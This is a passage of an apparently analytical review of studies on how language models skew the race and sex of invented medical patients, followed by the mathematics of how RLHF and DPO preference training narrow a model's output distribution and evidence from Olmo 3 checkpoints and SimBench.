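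In *Coding Inequity*, a preliminary version from July 2023, Zack, Lehman and colleagues ran each prompt only five times and got a Black woman in 49 of 50 sarcoidosis cases. If the true rate were 81%, a result that extreme would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The model, the prompts or the settings had presumably changed between the two runs, which is a reason to report the date of any such figure.

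The vignettes for other diseases were similarly skewed. Among those that gave a sex, women made up 97% of rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 66% and 76% of real patients. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally, GPT-4 mostly wrote about men. It generally under-represented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it over-represented them. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference.

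The sarcoidosis and arthritis results look like exaggerations of real differences, but the heart disease results don't. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* used the same design for 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 made 878 of 1,000 hypertension patients men, though men are about 49% of real patients. It over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. The later GPT-4o did somewhat better, over-representing men in 11 conditions by an average of 19 points and women in the other four by 17. It still made 927 of 1,000 heart attack patients men, compared with a real share of about 61%.

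### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps could in principle cover who gets a disease. Docking and colleagues tested this in 2026 with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. They used Zack and colleagues' 18 conditions with ten prompts and told the models that the population was American. They ran each prompt 100 times for each condition on each model, which produced 36,000 vignettes.

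The table gives the median error across the 18 conditions in percentage points, with the range in brackets. Positive numbers mean the model produced too many patients from a group. The GPT-4 column uses the earlier published results.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +15 | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| Asian patients | – | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
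| Hispanic patients | – | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| White patients | – | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Women | – | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |
| Conditions with at least one race off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 (67%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Conditions with sex off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 (67%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |

The small medians for Asian patients can be misleading because a group that makes up 5% of real patients can't be under-represented by more than five points, even if the model leaves it out completely. The ranges also show that models do not all share the same stereotypes. GPT-4 over-represented Asian patients for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, but o3-mini did not over-represent them for any condition. It under-represented them by 37 points in one condition, which is possible only if they make up at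 least 37% of the real patients.

Docking and colleagues measured the word overlap between pairs of vignettes and found that fewer than 0.1% of the pairs were near-duplicates. A teacher who read a dozen would see different symptoms, histories and wording, and could easily miss that nearly all the patients were of one race.

The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than the rest of the study. Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4, so the prompts differ slightly. They argue that naming the United States should have helped the newer models, which would make the comparison conservative. Naming the country probably mattered little, since Zack and colleagues found that it hardly changed GPT-4's results. The newer models had large racial errors on only two and four more of the 18 conditions than GPT-4 did. The study is good evidence that reasoning did not fix the problem, but weaker evidence that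 reasoning made it worse.

Docking and colleagues suggest one way that reasoning could skew a model's choice of patients. They read R1's written reasoning for 20 randomly chosen vignettes and found that it justified the choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures. This would explain much of the skew, because sarcoidosis is more prevalent in Black people, but a model that applies this as a rule to every new patient will make all of them Black. The sample is only about one in 900 of R1's vignettes, though. Even if none of the 20 cited a figure, up to about 14% of all the reasoning traces might do so. Written reasoning may also leave out whatever determined the choice. A better test would run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

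### Guessing the sex of a patient

In a related experiment, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* gave models descriptions of patients that left out only the sex. Clinicians wrote 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis, and four models had to answer "male" or "female" ten times for each. At the middle temperature setting, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek's chat model 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%.

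The answers depended heavily on the medical specialty. All four models called every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female and every cardiology and urology patient male. These results are less general than they sound, because the 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties and most specialties had only one or two. A figure of 100% for psychiatry may mean that a model gave the same answer ten times to a single vignette.

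Forcing a model to guess whether a patient is male or female can't show whether it is relying on a stereotype or choosing the likelier answer. If 60% of psychiatric patients are women, "female" is the best guess for each one, so a model that always makes the best guess will say it 100% of the time. It therefore doesn't quite follow, as the study argues, that models following real base rates would sometimes answer "male" because men also get depression and anxiety. Forced guessing does show that a moderate real difference can become a total one in a model's answers, which is harmful when those answers become a dataset.

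When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o mini declined to assign a sex in every case, Claude in 84%, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. Much of the skew came from a question that required the models to choose a sex. Asking for a complete vignette has a similar effect, because the model has to give the patient a sex and race.

### Where the patient's sex and race sit inside a model

Ahsan and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where a disease name begins to affect the demographics of the patient the model invents. They needed access to a model's internal calculations, so they used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an early, small model in the open Olmo family. Given Zack and colleagues' prompts, it showed skews similar to GPT-4's. Its sarcoidosis patients were 98% female and 69% Black, its multiple sclerosis patients were 94% female, and its hepatitis B patients were 74% Asian. The paper compares the hepatitis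 B figure with a real share of 21.1%, but that number comes from a report on prevalence and is probably the proportion of Asian adults who have had the infection, rather than the proportion of patients who are Asian.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Ahsan and colleagues first ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male". They then inserted these at the disease name in a request for a vignette, trying one layer at a time. They scored each attempt as

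(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before patching and p* is the probability afterwards. A score of 1 means that the patch raised the probability all the way to 100%.

The effect for sex was concentrated in a middle layer, at the last part of the disease name. Copying the activations at normal strength didn't change the patients, but at double strength or more, every sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis patient became a man. In one example, Sarah Johnson, 42, became John Smith, 45, with much the same medical history. Activations taken from the word "prostate" also worked, and they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences about people in stereotypically female jobs, such as nurses.

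Race was harder to change. It depended on both early and middle layers, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

These results suggest that the model links a disease name to a sex before it writes any of the vignette. That would help explain why sampling many vignettes produces so little variety. But strengthening activations beyond their normal level shows only that this part of the model can control the patient's sex, and other parts may normally determine it. The experiment also covers only one small model, and larger ones may work differently.

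### Did the model just give a typical patient?

The main objection to these audits, which Docking and colleagues raise themselves, is that a prompt for one case encourages a model to describe the textbook patient. A model that describes that patient 1,000 times has arguably followed instructions each time.

If "typical" means the most common kind of patient, this does not explain the skew for sarcoidosis. Black Americans have a higher rate of the disease, but there are almost five times as many White Americans, so on Hena's rates White patients should outnumber Black patients by about 1.7 to 1. It does not explain the skew for hypertension either, because men are about half of real patients but were 88% of the patients GPT-4 generated. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese models, found that Ernie made 79.2% of its hypertension patients men, compared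 with 42.4% in national data.

"Typical" could instead mean the patient people most readily associate with a disease. This meaning fits the results much better, but it is close to the definition of a stereotype.

A more direct test is to ask for realistic proportions, which should shrink the skew if it is only a response to being asked for one case. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, its case mix barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, the mix changed but became no more realistic, because the model over-represented women and Black patients for every disease, whatever the real proportions.

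Xing and Gouliev tested five models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They instructed each model to follow the real demographic distribution and avoid stereotypes, and generated 100 patients for each of ten diseases. Every model still deviated significantly from the real distribution for every disease.

The paper reports p-values, which don't show which groups a model over-represented, but it is possible to work backwards from them. After removing the correction for multiple tests, all five models have exactly the same p-value for sarcoidosis. The most likely reason is that each gave all 100 patients the same race. If every patient belongs to a group whose real share is q, then

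χ² = 100 × (1/q − 1)

and the p-value they share corresponds to a q of about 32%, close to the Black share of real patients. So all five models almost certainly produced 100 Black patients out of 100, despite instructions to follow the real distribution. The same calculation suggests that DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 3 did this for HIV as well, where the real share is around 40%.

This is strong evidence that asking models for a realistic mix of patients isn't enough to get one. Models could fail at this even if they interpret the request correctly. Each call produces one patient with no record of the others, so the model would have to choose at random with the right odds. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o couldn't do this even when choosing between A and B.

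Asking for many patients at once avoids that difficulty, because the model can keep track of the mix. There is less evidence on this approach, and none of it concerns named diseases. Veenhuizen and O'Malley requested British cohorts without steering the demographics, and the results were far from the census. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), which also evaluates models on the population they produce, found inflated depression scores in every group it could check.

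A test of this objection would give the same model four requests: a typical patient with the disease, a randomly chosen one, a list of 100, and a table of each group's share of real patients. If only the first answer is skewed, the objection is right. If both single patients are skewed but the list is accurate, the model has trouble making random choices across separate calls. If the table is accurate but the list is skewed, the model has learned the proportions but doesn't use them. An inaccurate table would suggest that it hasn't learned them. None of these audits made all four requests. On the present evidence, a tendency to produce textbook cases probably explains part of the skew, but it can't explain why asking for realistic proportions helps so little.

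### Teaching cases and synthetic records

The skew matters in practice under either explanation, because people use the vignettes in bulk. Suppose a student, or a diagnostic program in training, took GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients as a fair sample from a population that is 13% Black. The implied relative risk would be

(96.6 / 3.4) / (13 / 87) ≈ 190

If the invented patients were representative, Black people would have 190 times everyone else's risk of sarcoidosis, when the real ratio is about three. A doctor who learned from these patients would be slow to suspect the disease in anyone else.

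Checks on generated cases often miss this kind of error. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) describes synthetic cancer records that undergo automatic checks on tumour staging and medical vocabulary. The language model fills in the demographic details, which are not checked against a real population. The paper warns against using such records to study health disparities without a separate audit. A teaching study, *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, acknowledges that it also did not systematically check its cases for demographic bias.

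Cases written by people are also an imperfect standard. According to *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, researchers who turn real patient records into vignettes rarely check whether the set matches the population. But a popular model's defaults can affect thousands of courses at once, rather than the single set of cases that one author writes.

### Newer models and untested base models

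The newest models in these audits came out in the first half of 2025, and no comparable audit of a model released in 2026 seems to have appeared yet. Recent work has focused instead on whether a model treats a given patient differently when only the stated race or sex changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), for example, tests six families of models this way.

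The results of such tests vary widely. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three newer models the same description of headache, nausea and disturbed vision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred 96.7% of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of young women. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed a gap in the same direction, and it disappeared at age 65 in all three models. The models tended to diagnose the young women with a condition that mainly affects women of childbearing age, and then treated the case as less urgent. By contrast, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found only very small effects when GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed dental X-rays.

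Wong's results come from a single set of symptoms, but they show that recent models still rely heavily on associations between disease and sex. This is a reason to doubt that the skew in invented patients has gone away. The results don't measure how large that skew is now, because a model could treat every patient it is given fairly and still invent a badly skewed cohort.

All the audits of invented patients tested models after post-training. Their results combine the effects of the training text, the tuning and the prompt, so they can't show whether tuning created the skew, increased it or reduced it. Comparing GPT-4 with o3-mini or R1 can't isolate the effect of tuning, because those models differ in almost every way, including their training text. Ahsan and colleagues were best placed to separate these causes, because OLMo's base model is public, but they generated vignettes only with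 the instruction-tuned version.

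## What preference training does to a distribution

In principle, the mathematics of preference training can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the training text. It predicts how often a tuned model should give each answer, based on how often the model gave that answer before tuning and how raters judged it.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, RLHF tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

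expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the tuned model's output distribution, and π₀ is the output distribution of the model before preference training. This starting model can be a base model, but it has usually had instruction tuning already. The expected reward is the average score that the reward model gives to the tuned model's answers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the starting model:

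KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the tuned model gives them 95% and 5% of the time. The divergence is then 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30), or about 0.20. Unlike total variation distance, the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them here gives about 0.32.

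The number β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. To find the best distribution at a given price, consider what happens when a sliver of probability moves to an answer y with reward r(y). Per unit of probability, the total changes by

r(y) − β × (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1)

At the optimum, this value must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability towards the answer with the larger value would improve the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

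π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as an exponential tilt of the original distribution. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the original odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward. DPO has the same optimum.

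Papers use β in opposite ways. In the objective above, β multiplies the penalty, so a small β lets the model move far from its starting point. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) divides the penalty by β, so a large β has that effect there. All the values of β below multiply the penalty.

### When raters disagree

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum does to a disagreement among raters. Suppose a share p of raters prefer A to B. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will give A a score that is ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than B's. Putting this gap into the formula gives

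odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

If a starting model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, 55% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1, the odds of A over B after training are (70/30) × (55/45)^10, or about 17 to 1. B's share falls from 30% to about 5%, even though 45% of raters preferred it. The table shows B's share after training for other splits and other values of β.

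| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 34% | 76% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 26% | 5% | about one in a billion |
| 80% | 10% | 0.00004% | practically zero |

If raters split evenly between answers A and B, both answers have the same reward, so training leaves their original proportions unchanged at any β. With β = 1, a nearly even split changes the proportions only slightly. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, training with β = 1 would reproduce the raters' split exactly. If every rater prefers A, the fitted reward gap is infinite and B disappears at any β.

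At β = 0.1, the result is very sensitive to small changes in the raters' views. B's share is 5% if 55% of raters prefer A, but 76% if 45% do. A sample of 100 raters has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance could decide which answer dominates. The result also depends on the split among raters, not the split in the population a researcher wants to simulate. OpenAI's early raters, many of whom were not American, could easily have had a different majority view from American voters.

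The same thing happens with more than two answers if a single set of scores can describe the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the starting model gave all four answers equally often and β were 0.1, the tuned model would answer with a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

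Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people have no strong preference. A slight preference can be enough to cause this, though an exactly even split would not. If 52% of raters favour one word and the model initially used both equally, the favoured word's share rises to 69% at β = 0.1 and above 99.9% at β = 0.01. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already traced this kind of bias to the KL penalty and called the extreme case "preference collapse".

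### Why the penalty is weak protection

The penalty can keep a model from collapsing onto one answer but still leave other answers too rare to appear in a sample. Without it, a model could earn the maximum reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that the penalty explains how RLHF-style training avoids this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could give. But that probability could be as low as one in a billion, and a researcher who draws 1,000 simulated patients would almost certainly not see that answer.

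GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the settings commonly used for this training define a target distribution with a single peak. A model that collapses under those settings has reached that target, so better optimisation or more computing power wouldn't prevent the collapse.

A small gap in reward can produce a single peak when β is small. If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-scoring answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. A reward model that scores answers on a continuous scale rarely gives two of them exactly the same score, so there is nearly always a gap to amplify.

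Equal rewards can also lead to a single peak if the starting model already strongly favoured one answer. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where every correct solution typically gets 1 and every wrong one gets 0. The formula then keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions. If one was 15 times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards, whatever the value of β.

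When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one the tuned model gives more often. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and an answer about one-seventh as likely has a reward of 1. The tuned model gives the common answer more often if β is above roughly 0.13, and the rarer one if β is below that. The two are equally likely only at that value, so tuning β is a poor way to keep a model producing several good answers.

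Researchers disagree about which part of the objective reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. The two accounts are compatible. The penalty combines an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading answers out, with a bonus for answers to which the starting model assigned high probability. Both bonuses have the same weight, β, and at the usual settings the entropy bonus is too small to offset the reward. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two bonuses separately, one of several changes to the objective that researchers have tried.

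Training can also produce less variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to output either 1 or 2, rewarding both numbers equally and giving no reward for anything else. The model should therefore have kept its original mix of 1s and 2s. Instead, in all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, it ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

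The small penalty for collapse probably helps to explain this. If a model starts at 70% A and 30% B and stops giving B entirely, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.70), or about 0.36. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0036 points of reward, compared with a full point for a correct answer. The original mix is still optimal, but only by a tiny margin. Training uses random samples of the model's answers, so a chance run of 1s can shift the mix, and the penalty does little to bring it back.

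### Raters' preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preference data themselves favour a narrow set of answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters do this with text, they will favour typical answers over equally good but unusual ones. The paper writes the reward as

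r(y) = usefulness of y + α × ln π₀(y)

where α measures how much raters favour text that the starting model finds likely. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness of y / β)

When raters consider several answers equally useful, preference training still makes the most common one even more likely, because it raises each answer's probability to a power greater than 1. A power of 2 would turn a 70/30 split into 84/16, and a power of 5 would turn it into about 99/1.

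To test for this preference, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used two large base models to measure how typical each answer was. When the gap in typicality was one standard deviation larger, the odds that raters found the more typical answer more helpful were 42% to 47% higher, depending on the base model.

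*Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader check of five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset and another mixed human and automatic judgements.

The HelpSteer result shows that raters' choices correlate with typicality, but not necessarily that typicality causes them. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, grammar or relevance, and a base model tends to give clear, grammatical text higher probability. Some of the apparent preference for typical text may therefore be a preference for good writing.

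The size of the effect on demographics depends heavily on the length of the answer. The study's estimate of α, about 0.6, uses the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.6 can't be put directly into the exponent. For example, in a 250-token vignette where only the word for the patient's race changes, the starting model might choose one race over another with odds of 70 to 30. The choice changes the average log probability by ln(70/30)/250, or about 0.003. Multiplying by 0.6 and dividing by a β of 0.1 gives about 0.02, which would raise the more common race's share only from 70% to 70.4%.

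If the relationship in HelpSteer holds at such a small scale, a general preference for typical text would barely affect the racial mix of long vignettes. It could matter far more for survey answers of one or two words, because one word makes up most of the text.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking training

Another common explanation is that supervised training is "mass-covering" while reinforcement learning is "mode-seeking", terms that refer to the two directions of KL divergence. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows that instruction tuning minimises KL(data ‖ model). Each answer is weighted by its probability in the data, so the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that appears in the data approaches zero. The model therefore has to give some probability to every answer in the data.

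RLHF minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the tilted distribution from the formula above. This direction weights each answer by the model's own probability, so ignoring part of the target adds relatively little to the divergence. If the target gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, a model that never gives B has an infinite divergence in the mass-covering direction, but only about 0.36 in the mode-seeking direction.

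GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the main problem is a narrow target distribution, and that the difference between mode-seeking and mass-covering training matters less than people think. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. Mode-seeking training puts the curve over one hump, while mass-covering training stretches it across both. The results differ only because one bell curve can't match two humps. A language model is flexible enough to match both, and a perfect match has zero divergence in either direction. Reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the new target can also have a single peak.

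That argument is about where training would end if it reached the optimum. The experiment with 1s and 2s shows that a flexible model can still miss a mixed target. This may be partly because the penalty for ignoring an answer is small in the mode-seeking direction.

Mass-covering training doesn't guarantee a representative model either, because it covers the demonstrations rather than the population. If every demonstration about sarcoidosis described a Black woman, a model that copied them perfectly would describe only Black women. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that supervised training has no built-in tendency towards too little variety, so it is a candidate for restoring variety.

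### How far the theory applies to real models

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and developers stop well before that, so it predicts the direction of change more reliably than the amount. Dierking and colleagues tested the predicted direction by training models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The favoured side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker penalty, as the formula predicts. Their training signal was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety training on an ordinary mixture of data would remove.

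The formula also treats each prompt separately, but raters compare answers to only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. They may never have seen a request for a sarcoidosis patient. The model's response to such a request depends on how it generalises from other prompts, which the formula can't predict. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, the shift spread to topics they had left out of training, and from multiple-choice questions to free-form answers.

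Not all developers use a fixed β. According to Lambert, the first RLHF system for language models adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value. Several recent recipes for reasoning and tool use, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. This sets β to zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero, and any mixture of the top-scoring answers is equally good. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. Precise figures such as the 5% in the worked example are therefore not predictions for any particular commercial model.

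Less variety is often an improvement. When a question has one correct answer, training is meant to concentrate the model's responses on it. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium mathematics problems than versions that kept more variety. The extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. Reducing variety can also filter out raters' mistakes. In the dataset used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error, which amplifying the majority preference helps remove. But amplifying the majority does harm when disagreement reflects real differences between people, as it does in a simulated opinion survey.

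For invented patients, the main uncertainty is whether the reward depends on demographics at all. If a reward model gives the same score to a vignette whatever the patient's race, the ideal optimum keeps the starting model's racial mix, including any skew from the training text or instruction tuning. But even a slight dependence could matter. If 52.5% of raters favoured vignettes about one race, the gap in reward would be about 0.1. At β = 0.1, that would multiply the odds of generating a patient of that race by 2.7, raising a starting share of 70% to 86%. Researchers could check for such a gap by scoring pairs of vignettes that differ only in the patient's race.

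## Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning

The formula for preference training predicts which way a model's answers should shift, but measuring the shift requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Two checkpoints of one model share their design and early training, so a consistent difference between their answers must come from the training in between, as long as researchers prompt both in the same way. This is hard to do because a base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

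In an early before-and-after comparison, published in 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of training, such as DPO for story writing and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. None of them separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

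### Olmo 3 at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from every stage. They tested the base model and 12 tuned checkpoints from three training lines. The Think line produces a model that reasons before it answers, and the Instruct line produces one that answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

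Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and conversations about contested values. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists in pairs:

semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

The result is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and close to 1 if they have little in common. The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

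| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

A second measure estimates the effective number of distinct answers among the 16. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The real losses may be larger, because the team ran every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, which would have given it more variety.

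The wording of the answers did not narrow in the same way. In the Think line's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Similarly, almost none of Docking and colleagues' vignettes were near-duplicates, but they repeatedly described the same kind of patient.

### Training data and training method

The Think and Instruct lines use the same training methods in the same order but lose variety at different stages, so the method alone can't explain the loss. The training data are an obvious possible cause. Think's supervised stage used about 2.3 million worked answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its examples, so training on answers from two similar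 models should produce a model whose output varies little.

Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, rather than from the base model. This stage therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, which is why Instruct's overall loss is 38%. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. It is weaker evidence that the wider range of sources caused the increase, because retraining an already narrow model on almost any new data might make its output more diverse. This comparison also can't establish how Instruct's data would have affected the base model directly.

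The DPO results have a similar problem. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed only 4% in the Think line because little variety was left to remove. That is plausible, but the two lines also used somewhat different preference data. The Instruct data included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model judged. A cleaner experiment would train the base model separately on each set of demonstrations, then run DPO on both resulting models with the same preference data.

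Both lines ended up with about the same diversity despite their different routes. The paper concludes that the data affect when and how sharply a model loses diversity, but perhaps not how much remains. Two lines that share a base model and a checkpoint are too few to establish a general minimum.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity partly because training changed them so little. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The RL-Zero models' stories won about as many comparisons with the base model's stories as they lost. The loss of diversity also depended on the reward. The versions rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's diversity on average, while the version rewarded for following format instructions kept 99%. These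 rewards come from automatic checks, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of RLHF, which rewards whatever people prefer.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the loss of variety came only from reasoning before answering, in which case users could avoid it by switching the reasoning off. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models went straight to the answer. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but variety did not recover, apart from small increases on two tasks. Switching reasoning on and off in this way would help to explain DeepSeek-R1's skewed patients, although this study measured the variety of texts and not the demographics of people in them.

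### Lost errors and lost viewpoints

Some of the variety that tuning removes is wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among only the correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of the lost variety had been wrong code. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on instructions about format, 83% did, so much of the variety lost on these tasks had been among correct answers.

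This defence of tuning doesn't apply to simulated populations, which should give wrong answers as often as real people do. The losses of diversity on value-laden conversations were among the largest in the study. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, the Think line had 78% less semantic diversity than the base model after its supervised stage and later training.

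A loss of diversity in meaning doesn't prove that any viewpoint disappeared. The team also used a classifier to test whether two texts contradict each other. By this measure, Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. The contradictions could mean that Think still expressed several positions, or that it was incoherent. The researchers say they can't tell which, and they can't use their measures to identify the perspectives a model has lost. A model could also keep varied arguments for the majority view while dropping the minority view.

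### Agreement and disagreement in SimBench

SimBench comes closer to the question of representation because it compares models with people. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets from surveys and experiments, with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions cover opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, gambles and even how funny a joke is. The prompt describes a group, and the model has to match the way that group's answers divided among the options. The score, which is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for an even split, is

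S = 100 × (1 − distance between model and people / distance between an even split and people)

Both distances are total variation distances. If people split evenly on a question, the second distance would be zero and the score would be undefined, so in practice the benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset.

The results include 13 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all post-training, so these comparisons cover all the stages together. They grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as the entropy of the answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. The measure runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when the answers divide evenly.

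Tuning improved accuracy most on questions where people agreed, by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, beyond which the base models were more accurate. An entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 between two options, or to shares such as about 50%, 25%, 12%, 8% and 5% among five. Many survey questions are at least that divisive.

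The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but this figure appears to describe averages over groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the scatter. In a separate analysis of individual questions, disagreement, the choice of model and the choice of dataset together explained only about 17% of the variation in error, so the trend, though real, is a poor predictor for any single question.

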